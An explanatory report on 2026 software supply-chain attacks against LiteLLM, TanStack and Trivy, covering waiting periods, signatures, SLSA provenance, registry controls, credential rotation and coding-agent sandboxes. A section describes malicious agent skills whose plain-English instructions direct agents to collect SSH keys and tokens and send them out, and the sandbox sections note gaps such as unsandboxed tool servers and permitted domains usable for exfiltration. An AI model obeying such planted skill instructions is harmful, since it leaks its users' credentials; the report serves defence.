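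The objection that waiting periods rely on other people installing first would matter more if nearly everyone waited. About 9% of the projects in the Dependabot study used a wait, and nearly half of LiteLLM's installs fetched the newest version, so there are still many early installers. If waits became the default everywhere, discovery would depend more on scanners and maintainers. The delay would at least give them time to find malicious code, which they don't have when thousands of machines install a release in its first hour.

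### What happens to urgent security fixes?

A waiting period delays security fixes as well as malicious releases. In April, attackers tried to exploit an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM 36 hours after the warning entered GitHub's global database. LiteLLM recommended version 1.83.10, which was out by 22 April. If it came out that day, a strict seven-day wait would have blocked it until 29 April, three days after the first known attempt. An earlier release, 1.83.7, already had the fix, so a company with the same waiting period could have installed that version sooner.

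Pins can delay security fixes for longer than waiting periods do, because pins don't expire. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised people to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. According to LiteLLM's later notice, 1.82.6 already contained the SQL injection flaw, which was still unannounced in March. A company that pinned its gateway to 1.82.6 that month and left it there avoided the malware but was open to attack through the flaw in April.

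Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default, and developers can override it for a single install in pip or uv. PyPI advises combining a waiting period with a scanner that reports known vulnerabilities, so that developers know when to make an exception. Scanning is also necessary because a waiting period doesn't protect against ordinary vulnerabilities. Datadog points out that these are in releases that passed any waiting period long ago.

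One participant in the discussion of Woodruff's proposal warned that exempting fixes from the wait would encourage attackers to target whatever is exempt, for example by presenting a malicious release as a security update. This is a real danger when a developer overrides the wait because of an alarming message. The danger is smaller with Dependabot, which identifies security updates from published advisories, so a claim in the release notes isn't enough to skip the wait.

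## What do signatures and provenance attestations prove?

Signatures and provenance attestations prove where a file came from, but not that it is safe to run. A valid signature shows that a particular key or workflow signed that file. A provenance attestation identifies the workflow that built or uploaded the file, and sometimes the source code it started from. A missing attestation could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026 if the project's earlier releases had included attestations. The TanStack malware in May had valid attestations, and LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the October malware.

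### How does a workflow sign and upload a release?

Traditionally, a project keeps a private key and signs every release with it. Users check the signatures with the matching public key. Anyone who copies the private key can sign malware in the project's name until users stop trusting that key.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need to store a key. PyPI and npm both use it for attestations. A release from GitHub usually goes through these steps:

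1. A maintainer starts the release workflow, and GitHub gives the job an identity token. This is a short-lived signed statement of the repository, workflow file and branch that the job is running from.
2. The job builds the package files and calculates their hashes.
3. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with the identity token. Sigstore returns a certificate that ties the key to the workflow and expires within minutes.
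4. The job signs a statement containing the hashes and details of the release, then discards the private key.
5. The signature goes into a public log, which lets users confirm later that the job signed before the certificate expired.
6. The job presents an identity token to PyPI or npm. If the token matches the workflow that the project registered as its trusted publisher, the registry returns a short-lived upload token.
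7. The job uploads the files and their attestations.

Trusted publishing, the exchange in step 6, controls who may upload, while signing produces evidence for users. Both rely on the identity token, so malicious code that takes this token from a running job can upload files and sign them, as the attacker did at TanStack.

Projects can use trusted publishing only from build services that the registry supports. In its April incident report, PyPI listed GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported. LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI in March, so the company would have had to move its publishing job before it could stop using a stored token.

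To check an attestation, a user calculates the file's hash, compares it with the signed one, and verifies the certificate and the log entry. The user must also check that the attestation names the workflow they expect, because anyone with a GitHub account, including an attacker who publishes a lookalike package, can get a valid attestation for their own repository.

### What does each kind of evidence establish?

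PyPI displays two kinds of attestation, and a file can have one without the other. A PyPI Publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*). SLSA build provenance links the file to a source commit, a build platform and the build instructions. npm's built-in provenance is also SLSA build provenance.

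| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash from the registry | The user has the same file as the registry | Who made the file |
| Signature with a stored key | Someone with the key signed the file | Whether that person was a maintainer |
| Keyless signature | The named workflow signed the file | What the workflow put in the file |
| PyPI Publish attestation | The named trusted publisher uploaded the file | Which source code went into the file |
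| SLSA build provenance | Where the build ran, from which commit and with which instructions | Whether the source is safe and, below Level 3, whether something interfered with the build |

SLSA grades builds on three levels, which are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5 for protecting model weights. At Level 1, the project supplies a record of how it built the package, but the record is easy to fake. At Level 2, a hosted service such as GitHub runs the build and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing credentials away from the code that runs during the build.

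In a post about the TanStack attack, the SLSA project (2026) describes the difference between Levels 2 and 3 in terms of trust. The user trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline at Level 2, and the build platform at Level 3. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so the user relies on whoever controls the shared workflow.

Level 2 is still useful against impostors. In December 2022, an outsider uploaded a package to PyPI under the name of one that PyTorch distributed elsewhere. PyPI did not support attestations at the time. Today, the outsider could upload the same package but couldn't produce provenance from PyTorch's repository, so a user who required that provenance would reject the package.

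### Would attestations have stopped the March releases of LiteLLM?

PyPI attestations could have helped users tell the malicious LiteLLM releases from the clean ones, but only if LiteLLM had already been using them. Dholakia and Jaff reported that the company published with a stored PyPI token until March and planned its move to trusted publishing afterwards. A user who required attestations in March would have had to reject every LiteLLM release, including the clean ones.

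If earlier releases had carried attestations, the stolen token would have let the attackers upload files but not sign them as LiteLLM's workflow. PyPI recommends attestations partly because they let users notice when a release didn't come through the usual workflow. The attackers might then have tried to run the real workflow. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* identifies Dholakia's GitHub account as a pivot point in the attack, so the attackers had some of the access this required. But running the workflow would have taken more steps than uploading two files with a token.

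Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious March releases of LiteLLM and Axios had no matching releases on GitHub, and suggested checking for this to spot suspicious packages. The check needs no cryptography and works for projects that have never published an attestation. However, someone who controls a maintainer's GitHub account can easily defeat it by creating a release there too. It would not have helped in October, when GitHub had an official tag for 1.107.0.

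Trusted publishing prevents attacks that use a stolen publishing token if the project also deletes its old tokens, which Ultralytics had not done in 2024. In that case, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* fairly says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". An attacker can still publish through the trusted workflow itself, as the next two attacks show.

### Why did the TanStack malware have valid provenance?

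The attacker's code took an identity token from TanStack's release job and used it to get signing certificates from Sigstore. The attestations on the malicious releases correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch, and users could not tell them from the attestations on genuine releases.

Several reports described these as valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project says this is wrong, because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or affecting a later build's environment. At TanStack, the attacker did all three.

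The SLSA project has an interest in defending its scale, but its published requirements support the correction. A platform that met them would have blocked the route through the shared cache, but it would not have fixed TanStack's unsafe pull-request job, because SLSA doesn't grade a workflow's triggers or permissions. An attacker can use a job like that to steal publishing credentials directly.

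Stricter checks by users would not have helped much either. The malicious versions would have passed a check for the expected repository, workflow and branch, because the attacker's code was running inside the build that the record accurately described.

One anomaly was visible in TanStack's build system, where both release jobs failed their tests but new versions appeared on npm while they ran. The SLSA project suggests an alert for any release that comes from a failed job, and says it could have cut the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because the first report came about half an hour after the first upload. An alert could have shortened the exposure by no more than that, and npm's rules would still have kept TanStack from removing most of the files. The alert also wouldn't be triggered if an attacker's malware let the tests pass.

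### What did the signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0 mean?

The signature on the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images was genuine. Since version 1.83.0, LiteLLM had signed its images with a single stored key so that users could, in its words, "independently verify they came from us". The 1.107.0 images did come from LiteLLM's release system, but the code came from the attacker.

Public accounts of the attack don't seem to record whether the PyPI files had an attestation or, if they did, which source it named. LiteLLM's release process suggests what an attestation would have contained. After March, the company put its release workflow and its code in separate repositories to make the release credentials harder to reach. In October, according to Wang, the attacker changed the release repository so that the workflow fetched the package from a malicious repository.

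GitHub's identity token describes the repository that contains the workflow, but not other code that the workflow downloads. A PyPI Publish attestation for 1.107.0 would therefore have named LiteLLM's usual release repository and workflow, as it would for a clean release.

SLSA build provenance made from the same token would probably have pointed to a commit in the release repository. Anyone with read access to that repository could have seen the attacker's change in the commit, but an automatic check of the repository and workflow names would have passed. Splitting the repositories protected the credentials, but it also meant that provenance would record the release script as the source instead of LiteLLM's own code.

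None of the common tools would have flagged the provenance. Cosign, which LiteLLM recommends for checking its images, would have accepted the signature. pip doesn't check attestations during an ordinary install. PyPI now shows warnings when a project's provenance changes, but it added them only in November, and the name of LiteLLM's release workflow had not changed anyway.

### Do pip, uv and npm check attestations?

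In an ordinary install, pip, uv and npm check that a downloaded file matches the registry's hash, but they don't require an attestation. npm users can check signatures and attestations afterwards by running `npm audit signatures`. People who never run such a check get no direct protection from attestations, although a researcher who does may warn others sooner.

Refusing every package without an attestation would be impractical for most developers, because many legitimate packages have none. Pogorelec quotes Nicole Harris, who works on PyPI's design, as saying that attestations are often missing from older releases and from projects that haven't set up trusted publishing. Harris stresses that a missing attestation doesn't make a release malicious.

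Long dependency lists make it even harder to require an attestation for every package. By one count, installing DSPy brought in 72 packages. If each package independently had a 90% chance of having an attestation, the chance that all 72 did would be 0.9⁷², or about 0.05%. At 99%, it would still be less than half.

A more practical rule is to refuse a release only when the project's earlier releases had attestations and the new one doesn't. The JavaScript installer pnpm has offered this as an optional setting since late 2025. The rule doesn't affect projects that have never used attestations, and it would block a thief who uses an old token to upload to a project that normally provides them. Something similar happened to Mistral's Python library in May, when an attacker bypassed its trusted publishing. However, the rule would have accepted the TanStack releases.

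PyPI has taken a gentler approach. Its project pages now have a Security tab, and Pogorelec lists the conditions that produce a warning:

- Only some of a release's files have attestations.
- Files in the same release come from different repositories or build systems.
- The release comes from a different repository or workflow than a previous version.
- The project used to provide attestations and has stopped.

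PyPI shows the warnings at the top of the project's web page, so someone running `pip install` won't see them. The malicious agent-framework releases came out on 17 November, after PyPI had added the warnings. If Microsoft's earlier releases had attestations, the page for 1.26.1 would have shown a warning for the 31 minutes before PyPI quarantined the release. That warning would not have stopped build machines and coding agents that install packages automatically.

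Even people who look at the page may not understand it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, paid for interviews with maintainers, security researchers and package users before the redesign. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that terms such as "provenance" needed explaining, that people couldn't tell from a status indicator alone what it demonstrated, and that most users cared more about what a package did than about its security. A simple green mark could have done harm in May, because TanStack's malicious versions would have qualified for one.

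Warnings also have innocent causes, such as an organization renaming itself or moving its code. Suppose an application uses 72 packages that each publish monthly, and 1% of releases legitimately change their repository or workflow. The developers would get about nine warnings a year. If an attack on one of these packages triggered a warning once every ten years, roughly one warning in 90 would be real. Nine a year is few enough to investigate, but a developer who has seen dozens of harmless warnings may dismiss a real one. Automatically holding the release until someone has reviewed it would be safer than displaying a message.

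### What has LiteLLM gained from keyless signing?

LiteLLM moved from a stored key to keyless signing in November, starting with the test version 1.111.0-dev.3. A thief who copies a stored key can sign malware on another computer, where LiteLLM can't see it. With keyless signing, a thief has to sign through LiteLLM's workflow, and a public log records the signature. LiteLLM could watch that log for unexpected signatures.

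The company also no longer has to persuade users to accept a replacement key, as it had to on 23 October, less than two weeks after an attacker took over its GitHub organization. Users then had good reason to doubt a new key that appeared on GitHub. A week later, LiteLLM announced that GitHub showed the commit containing the new key as verified, and it added the key's fingerprint, a short code for recognizing the key, to its incident post.

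A user checking an image now has to know which workflow should have signed it. The instructions in LiteLLM's 4 December release notes, collected by Releasebot, require a certificate for the file `release.yml` on the main branch of the company's `project-releaser` repository. The October attacker's altered workflow would also have passed this check.

Cosign can also require a signature from a specific commit of the workflow. That check would probably have rejected the October images, because the attacker's edit created a new commit. It would also reject every image made after a legitimate edit until the user approved the new commit. LiteLLM could publish a list of approved commits, but it would have to keep the list somewhere an attacker with a hijacked GitHub account couldn't change it.

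The image signatures don't cover the Python package on PyPI. Someone who installs LiteLLM with pip has to rely on PyPI's attestations and their own checks.

Requiring signatures can also block genuine software. In the 1.86.0 release, LiteLLM published one of its three container images without a signature, so a company that enforced the check could not have installed that image. If this happened during an urgent security update, staff would have to choose between waiting and switching off the check.

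### Can anyone compare a release with its source?

After the October attack, SafeDep compared the hash of every file in the 1.107.0 source archive on PyPI with LiteLLM's public code. The two didn't match, but some of the differences were normal. Singh reports that the commit with the official 1.107.0 tag listed its version as 1.108.0. The archive matched a commit made nearly two hours later, except for five edited files.

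Four of the edits added the same harmless line about the project's description, and LiteLLM's clean releases also had these edits. The fifth file contained the attacker's change, an extra line in the build settings. The malicious files were only in the ready-built packages, which most people install, so someone who compared the source archive alone would have had just that line as evidence of tampering.

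A tool that flagged every difference would therefore have flagged clean LiteLLM releases too. If projects built each release from the unmodified commit they tag, a tool could treat any unexplained difference as suspicious. Projects could also publish a list of the files that each ready-built package should contain, which would have made the three extra files in 1.107.0 stand out.

Comparing text doesn't work for compiled code, such as the Rust components LiteLLM now includes. To check compiled files, someone has to rebuild them from source and see whether the results match. This requires a reproducible build, which produces byte-for-byte identical files from the same source and instructions, whoever runs it. Timestamps, file order and compiler versions can all change the output, so developers usually have to do some work to make a build reproducible.

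The SLSA project recommends rebuilders, independent groups that build packages from the public source on their own machines. A rebuilder of TanStack's packages would not have used the poisoned cache, so its files would have differed from the malicious ones. Users could also install the rebuilt packages and avoid the original project's pipeline. They would then depend on the rebuilder's security, and a rebuilder with many users would become an attractive target.

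In October, rebuilding from LiteLLM's official code would have produced a clean package that didn't match the one on PyPI, while rebuilding from the attacker's repository, which the altered workflow used, would have reproduced the malware exactly. Rebuilders need to decide in advance where a project's real source is, and stop if that location changes.

None of these methods detects malicious code that a maintainer or an attacker using a stolen account has added to the official source. If an attacker gets a change approved in the official repository, a faithful rebuild will include it.

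### Who should be able to approve a release?

PyPI advises projects to require approval before publishing. With trusted publishing from GitHub, a project can require someone to review each release before the job gets its upload token, which PyPI says makes a compromise harder. PyPI also recommends hardware keys for two-factor authentication because they are hard to phish with a fake login page.

The approval is only as secure as the account that gives it, and LiteLLM's attacker approved the October release with a stolen token. A hardware key protects the login, but that token came from a user who had already logged in. A project is better protected if someone has to touch a physical key for each release and the approval covers the exact source and file hashes. Without those hashes, a maintainer could approve a malicious release that looked routine. TanStack's maintainers started the release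 job themselves by accepting ordinary changes, and they would probably have approved it too.

A single owner also shouldn't be able to remove a project's protections, as LiteLLM's attacker did with the owner's token. A project could require a second owner to confirm such a change, or delay it by a day and notify every maintainer. These measures slow legitimate emergency fixes, so the project would need a tested procedure for urgent releases.

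Some protections work better at the registry, where someone who has taken over a GitHub organization can't switch them off. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to Pogorelec. This stops an attacker with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to an old version that many projects have pinned. PyPI could also hold each new release until a maintainer confirmed it on PyPI's own site with a hardware key. This would have interrupted both LiteLLM attacks, provided that the attacker couldn't confirm a release with just a stolen GitHub login or publishing token.

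Users could also check how a project approved its changes. SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track, which records who made a commit, whether the repository's protections were active and whether the change got the required reviews. In October the attacker turned off the protections and pushed the altered workflow without approval. A Source Track record for the release repository should have shown this, but one for LiteLLM's main code repository would not have, because the attacker did not tamper with the official source.

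Few developers could check all this for themselves. If an application has 72 dependencies, checking build provenance, source records and known vulnerabilities for each one takes 216 checks. The SLSA project proposes that a trusted verifier make these checks and publish one signed summary for each package, which an installer could check automatically. The verifier would have to decide what to accept, including what counts as the official source and how to treat an unreviewed change to a release workflow. The summary would therefore record the verifier's judgment of the package, whereas the attestations on TanStack's releases accurately recorded a compromised build.

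## How do sandboxes and short-lived credentials limit the damage?

Some malicious releases will get past pins, waiting periods and signature checks, so a company also has to limit what they can do once they run. To steal a credential, malware has to read it and send it out. A sandbox, which restricts the files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach, prevents the theft if it reliably blocks either step. Credentials that expire quickly or give access to only one resource reduce the loss when the sandbox fails. The main coding agents of 2026 come with sandboxes, but their usual settings leave gaps that a malicious package could exploit.

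### How should a project divide its build jobs?

In March, LiteLLM's vulnerability scanner could reach the PyPI publishing token because every step of the pipeline shared one environment. A safer pipeline uses at least two jobs. The first installs the dependencies, runs the tests and builds the package files on a machine that holds no publishing credential. The second uploads the finished files from a clean machine, without installing anything else. Malware in a scanner or a dependency then runs in the first job, where it has no access to the publishing token.

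Separating the build job from the publishing job protects the token, but malware in the build job can still alter the package before it is published. The jobs can also share a cache. At TanStack, a pull request left altered files in the cache that the release job used. A project therefore still needs to pin the dependencies in its build job and prevent its release job from loading files from jobs that outsiders can trigger.

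### Which network addresses does a program need?

A build job usually needs to contact only a few addresses, such as the registry and the site that hosts the code, so a company can permit those and block the rest. In March, the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to an address containing LiteLLM's name, and its backdoor fetched instructions from one imitating Checkmarx. In October, the data went to the lookalike litellm.dev. A sensible list of permitted addresses would have included none of these. The entries have to be exact, though, because a rule permitting any address containing "litellm" would have let two of the three through.

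A list of permitted addresses can block attackers' servers even if nobody has identified them. CanisterWorm, the npm worm from the same campaign as the March attack, got its instructions through the Internet Computer Protocol, a decentralized hosting network. Snyk notes that domain registrars and hosting companies can't take down such a server, but a machine that may contact only four known addresses can't reach it.

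Data can still leave a sandbox through a permitted service that accepts data from anyone with an account. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can give stolen data a way out. Claude Code's network filter also relies on the hostname that a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox can sometimes reach a server that isn't permitted. Companies that need stronger protection can install their own proxy to decrypt and check the traffic.

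### How much does a short lifetime help?

PyPI points out that a thief can use an ordinary publishing token long after stealing it, whereas the tokens from trusted publishing soon expire.

The attackers may have held LiteLLM's token for days before the malicious LiteLLM releases on 24 March. Snyk dates the theft to that same day, but according to Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026), the Trivy team had removed the malicious files from its distribution channels by about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, three hours after the attack on Trivy began. LiteLLM's pipeline may have fetched a leftover copy from somewhere else on 24 March. Otherwise, the attackers probably took the token on 19 March and kept it for five days. In that case, a one-day waiting period on Trivy would have protected LiteLLM, and a short-lived token would have expired long before 24 March.

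For a credential stolen at a random point in its life, the chance that it still works after a given delay is:

*1 − delay ÷ lifetime, or zero if the delay is longer than the lifetime*

The first reported tests of Amazon logins stolen in October came about four and a half hours after the malicious upload. After that long, a credential that lasts twelve hours has a 62% chance of still working, one that lasts six hours has a 25% chance, and one that lasts an hour will have expired. Attackers can avoid this delay by automating their first use of a credential, as the attacker did at TanStack, where the malware used the publishing token inside the release job. A short lifetime also gives little protection to a machine with a backdoor like the one used in October, which ran every hour.

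Narrow permissions help in these cases too. Snyk found that when the March malware ran inside a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together, it looked for the access token that Kubernetes gives to programs. If it found one, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and install its backdoor on every server. Both steps fail if the token lacks the necessary permissions. A LiteLLM gateway doesn't need to start programs on other servers, so its token shouldn't allow it.

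### Can a program use a key without holding it?

A broker is a separate program that adds a credential to a request after the request has left the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for coding agents:

1. The agent sends a request to its model provider with a meaningless placeholder where the key should be.
2. A proxy on the host computer, outside the sandbox, intercepts the request and checks whether the sandbox's configuration lists that service.
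3. If it does, the proxy looks up the real key on the host and writes it over the placeholder.
4. The proxy forwards the request to the provider.

In a sandbox like this, the October LiteLLM malware would have collected the placeholder instead of the model key. A gateway's virtual key, if stolen, works from any machine that can connect to the gateway, whereas the placeholder works only inside its sandbox. Malware in the sandbox can still send requests through the broker, so the account still needs a spending limit. Shutting down the sandbox ends that access, and the owner doesn't have to replace the key.

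NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, OpenShell, does something similar. A router outside the sandbox removes whatever credential the agent sends with a model request and adds the real one. But for other services, such as GitHub, OpenShell appears to pass credentials into the sandbox as environment variables, which malware there could read.

### What do coding agents' sandboxes restrict by default?

Coding agents choose and install packages themselves, often on a laptop that holds many credentials. An agent may install a package whose name the model invented and an attacker registered, or a malicious release of the right package.

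Asking the developer to approve each command is weak protection, because a normal install command doesn't reveal what the package will do. Anthropic also warns of approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. A sandbox restricts everything the command starts, including a package's install scripts.

The table gives the defaults that Anthropic and OpenAI documented between May and November 2026 for Claude Code and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

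| Where the agent runs | Where its commands can change files | Network access | What a malicious package might exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer, sandbox on | The project folder | Approved addresses, with a prompt for new ones | Commands can read most files on the computer |
| Codex on the user's computer | The current workspace | Off, with a prompt when a command needs it | A user who approves an install also gives it network access |
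| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | A separate virtual machine | A default list of permitted addresses | Permitted addresses, and the repository the agent is working on |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | A separate container | On during setup, then off | Packages install while secrets and the network are both available |

Claude Code's sandbox is optional on the user's own computer. The user turns it on with a command, and if it can't start, for example because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change a setting to block commands when the sandbox can't start.

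Even with the sandbox on, commands can read files outside the project by default. According to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a guide by the training company Jiangren, these include SSH keys and Amazon credentials, and commands also inherit the tokens in the user's environment. A newer setting can block access to these files or replace the credentials with placeholders. Without it, only the network filter can stop a malicious command from sending credentials out, and the user may have approved connections to github.com months earlier.

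Claude Code's built-in sandbox also doesn't cover MCP servers, the local tool servers that agents use, or hooks, the commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that both run unrestricted on the host. A tool server like the one that fetched the malicious LiteLLM release in March would therefore run outside the sandbox. Anthropic has a separate tool, still a research preview, that sandboxes the whole Claude Code process and its tool servers.

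Codex has the stricter default on a laptop because its network is off until the user allows it. For the cloud, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase, which can use the network to install dependencies, followed by an agent phase that is offline by default. Codex makes the environment's secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent phase starts. This protects the secrets from an agent tricked by misleading instructions. It protects them less well from a malicious package, since malware that runs on installation, or whenever Python starts, could run during setup. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the setup phase only the secrets the installation needs.

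Malware can also escape a sandbox later, through the project folder. Suppose an agent had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 into a project's own Python environment on 21 October, inside a sandbox that blocked all outgoing traffic. The theft would have failed, but the startup file would have stayed in the project. The malware would then have run with the developer's full permissions as soon as the developer started that environment's Python in an ordinary terminal. Both companies protect some sensitive files against such delayed attacks. Codex, for example, makes a project's Git folder read-only. But neither company's list of protected files would cover every package in a Python environment, so the developer has to run the project in a sandbox as well.

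*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 8 May, describes the company's own use of Codex. Staff can't turn off the sandbox requirement, Codex can contact only expected addresses without approval, and its login credentials stay in the operating system's secure store. Three days later, the TanStack worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The published rules cover what Codex does, so they wouldn't have applied to a package that an employee installed directly.

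### Malicious add-ons for agents

Agents also install skills, which are sets of instructions for particular tasks. In August 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had many installs. Then they added instructions to gather SSH keys, cloud credentials and publishing tokens and send them out, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

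One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Like PyPI's download totals, that figure doesn't show how many people installed them or how many lost anything. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that it believes attackers had reserved for later.

Someone who chose skills by age and popularity would have accepted the copies. A scanner that looks for malicious code could miss them too, because the harmful part can be instructions in ordinary English that the agent carries out with its own tools. A sandbox's network limits still apply to any command the agent runs to send data out. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but people who had already installed them have to delete them by hand.

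### The owner's token in LiteLLM's agent platform

The LiteLLM Agent Platform's agents needed only to propose code changes, but the platform held the organization owner's GitHub token, which the attacker took in October. Dholakia and Jaffer's *May Townhall Updates* records that two of LiteLLM's founders called the platform the company's "biggest bet yet" at a public meeting in May. Wang later described it as an experimental project.

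A token limited to one repository would have prevented most of the later steps of the attack. The attacker couldn't have used it to run jobs in LiteLLM's other internal repositories, which is how they stole two engineers' tokens. They also couldn't have turned off the restrictions on the release repository or changed the release workflow. They could still have read the code in that one repository and proposed changes to it, but another person would have had to accept those changes.

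This assumes that the chosen repository's automated jobs held no valuable secrets. A token that let the agents create branches there might also have let the attacker run those jobs and read their secrets. LiteLLM would therefore also have had to keep secrets out of those jobs, or stop the agents' account from triggering them.

Making the token short-lived would have helped less on its own. The platform would have needed a way to request a new token for each task, and an attacker who controlled the platform could have requested one too. In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token, and the agent receives only a credential limited to the repository access it needs. An attacker who got into the sandbox would find the limited credential, but the original token could still be stolen from the proxy.

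### What can't a sandbox do?

Like any broker, a gateway has to hold the real keys somewhere. A company can put a LiteLLM gateway in a sandbox, but the gateway still has to read its provider keys and contact the providers. The sandbox can block connections to all other addresses, which suits a gateway well because it may need only a handful. If a gateway had a strict list of allowed addresses, the October malware could have read all the provider keys in the database but not sent them to litellm.dev. The list gets longer and protects less if the gateway also connects to search engines and other tools for agents.

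Strict isolation also slows developers down. Docker, which many of them use to run databases and other services while testing, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests letting Docker commands run outside it. The sandbox also blocked Unix sockets, a type of local connection that the software company makandra needed for its tests. The Linux version couldn't permit only particular sockets, so makandra permitted all of them (Emanuel, 2026, *Claude Code Sandbox*).

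makandra wrote "We consider the risk acceptable", since Claude Code would otherwise be unable to run tests or would work outside the sandbox more often. That is a reasonable choice, but it matters which services are listening. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives a program control of the host computer. A company that wants strict isolation could give agents a separate virtual machine with its own copy of Docker, at the cost of more setup.

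### How did people notice the malware?

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, whose laptop froze when the March LiteLLM malware used up its memory, asked Anthropic's Claude to help confirm the cause. They downloaded a fresh copy of the package from PyPI inside an isolated container and found the malicious startup file in it. Claude also suggested the address for reporting it (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

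PyPI has let users report a project as malware since 2024, and it received 13 reports about LiteLLM. The first came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Assuming downloads came at a steady rate, acting on the first report immediately would have prevented about 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

PyPI automatically quarantines a project when enough trusted reporters flag it, but this isn't necessarily faster. With telnyx, the delay was nearly two hours. One reason for caution is that a mistaken quarantine would be disruptive. According to Snyk's timeline, PyPI made LiteLLM available again at 15:27 UTC on 24 March, more than two hours after quarantining it. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been over 200,000 installs in that period.

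The next attacker may write malware that doesn't crash the computer. Restricted networks provide another way to notice it, because they block and record a build job's attempt to contact an unfamiliar address. Claude Code notifies the user when a command tries to cross the sandbox boundary, and Codex can log each permitted or refused connection. When another tool raises an alarm, OpenAI's security staff use Codex's logs to find out what the user asked for and what the agent did. Such logs could help identify a malicious package that an agent installed without anyone typing the command.

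### Why isn't removing the package enough?

Both LiteLLM attacks installed a backdoor that stayed after the user removed the package. The March backdoor checked for new instructions every five minutes. Snyk found that it was receiving only YouTube links when researchers examined it, but the attackers could have replaced these with malware at any time.

For the October release, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises victims to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version. For the March attack, Snyk recommends building a fresh environment instead of upgrading the old one. Rebuilding is safer on a laptop too, since the backdoor may have installed something the published instructions don't mention. Many build machines are deleted after each job, which removes the backdoor, but the thief still has the credentials the job could read.

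Victims should create new credentials on a clean machine, or the malware may steal those as well. Victims of some npm worms have to remove the malware before they revoke any credentials, because it deletes files when a stolen token stops working.

### Which credentials should a victim replace first?

Snyk lists eight kinds of credential for March victims to replace, in no particular order. Ideally a victim cancels everything at once. A company that can't do so should start with the credentials that could let the thief get others:

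| Credential | What the thief could do in the meantime | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator logins, and anything that can read stored secrets | Copy the replacements or create new accounts | New accounts, keys and build jobs |
| Publishing tokens | Release malware under the victim's name | Releases that nobody on the team made |
| Other cloud logins | Copy files and run AI models | Access logs and unfamiliar machines |
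| Provider keys and gateway keys | Run up a bill | Usage by key |
| Database passwords and SSH keys | Read data and log in to servers | Every server that accepted the old key |

Cryptocurrency wallets don't fit into this order, because the owner can't cancel a stolen recovery phrase. Anyone whose wallet was on an infected machine should immediately move the money to a new wallet.

The backdoor's later activity can also add to the list of credentials to replace. A company that replaces only the credentials it remembers having on the machine may miss others that the malware fetched from elsewhere. The March malware tried to read secrets directly from Amazon's central secret stores, so Snyk tells victims to check those stores even if none of the secrets were saved on the infected computer.

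### What did incomplete rotation cost Trivy and LiteLLM?

Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials on 1 March, after the first break-in, but Aqua Security later acknowledged that the replacement "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used an old token to steal the new secrets.

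If a project replaces its pipeline's secrets one at a time while a thief still holds a token that can read them, the thief can read each new secret as soon as it is stored. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking all credentials at the same time before issuing any replacements. This stops the project's automated jobs until the new credentials are ready, so it helps to keep a list of every credential and the jobs that use it.

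The attackers used their remaining access on 19 March to publish malicious versions of Trivy, which led to the theft of LiteLLM's and telnyx's publishing tokens. LiteLLM's own mistake was failing to cancel the agent platform's master key, which staff had listed for revocation in May. A test login with the old key would have revealed this more than four months before the attacker used the key.

Cancelling the master key in May would have affected one experimental system. LiteLLM's much broader response in October interrupted releases for about two days, if a safe release was ready by the end of 23 October, as Wang expected.
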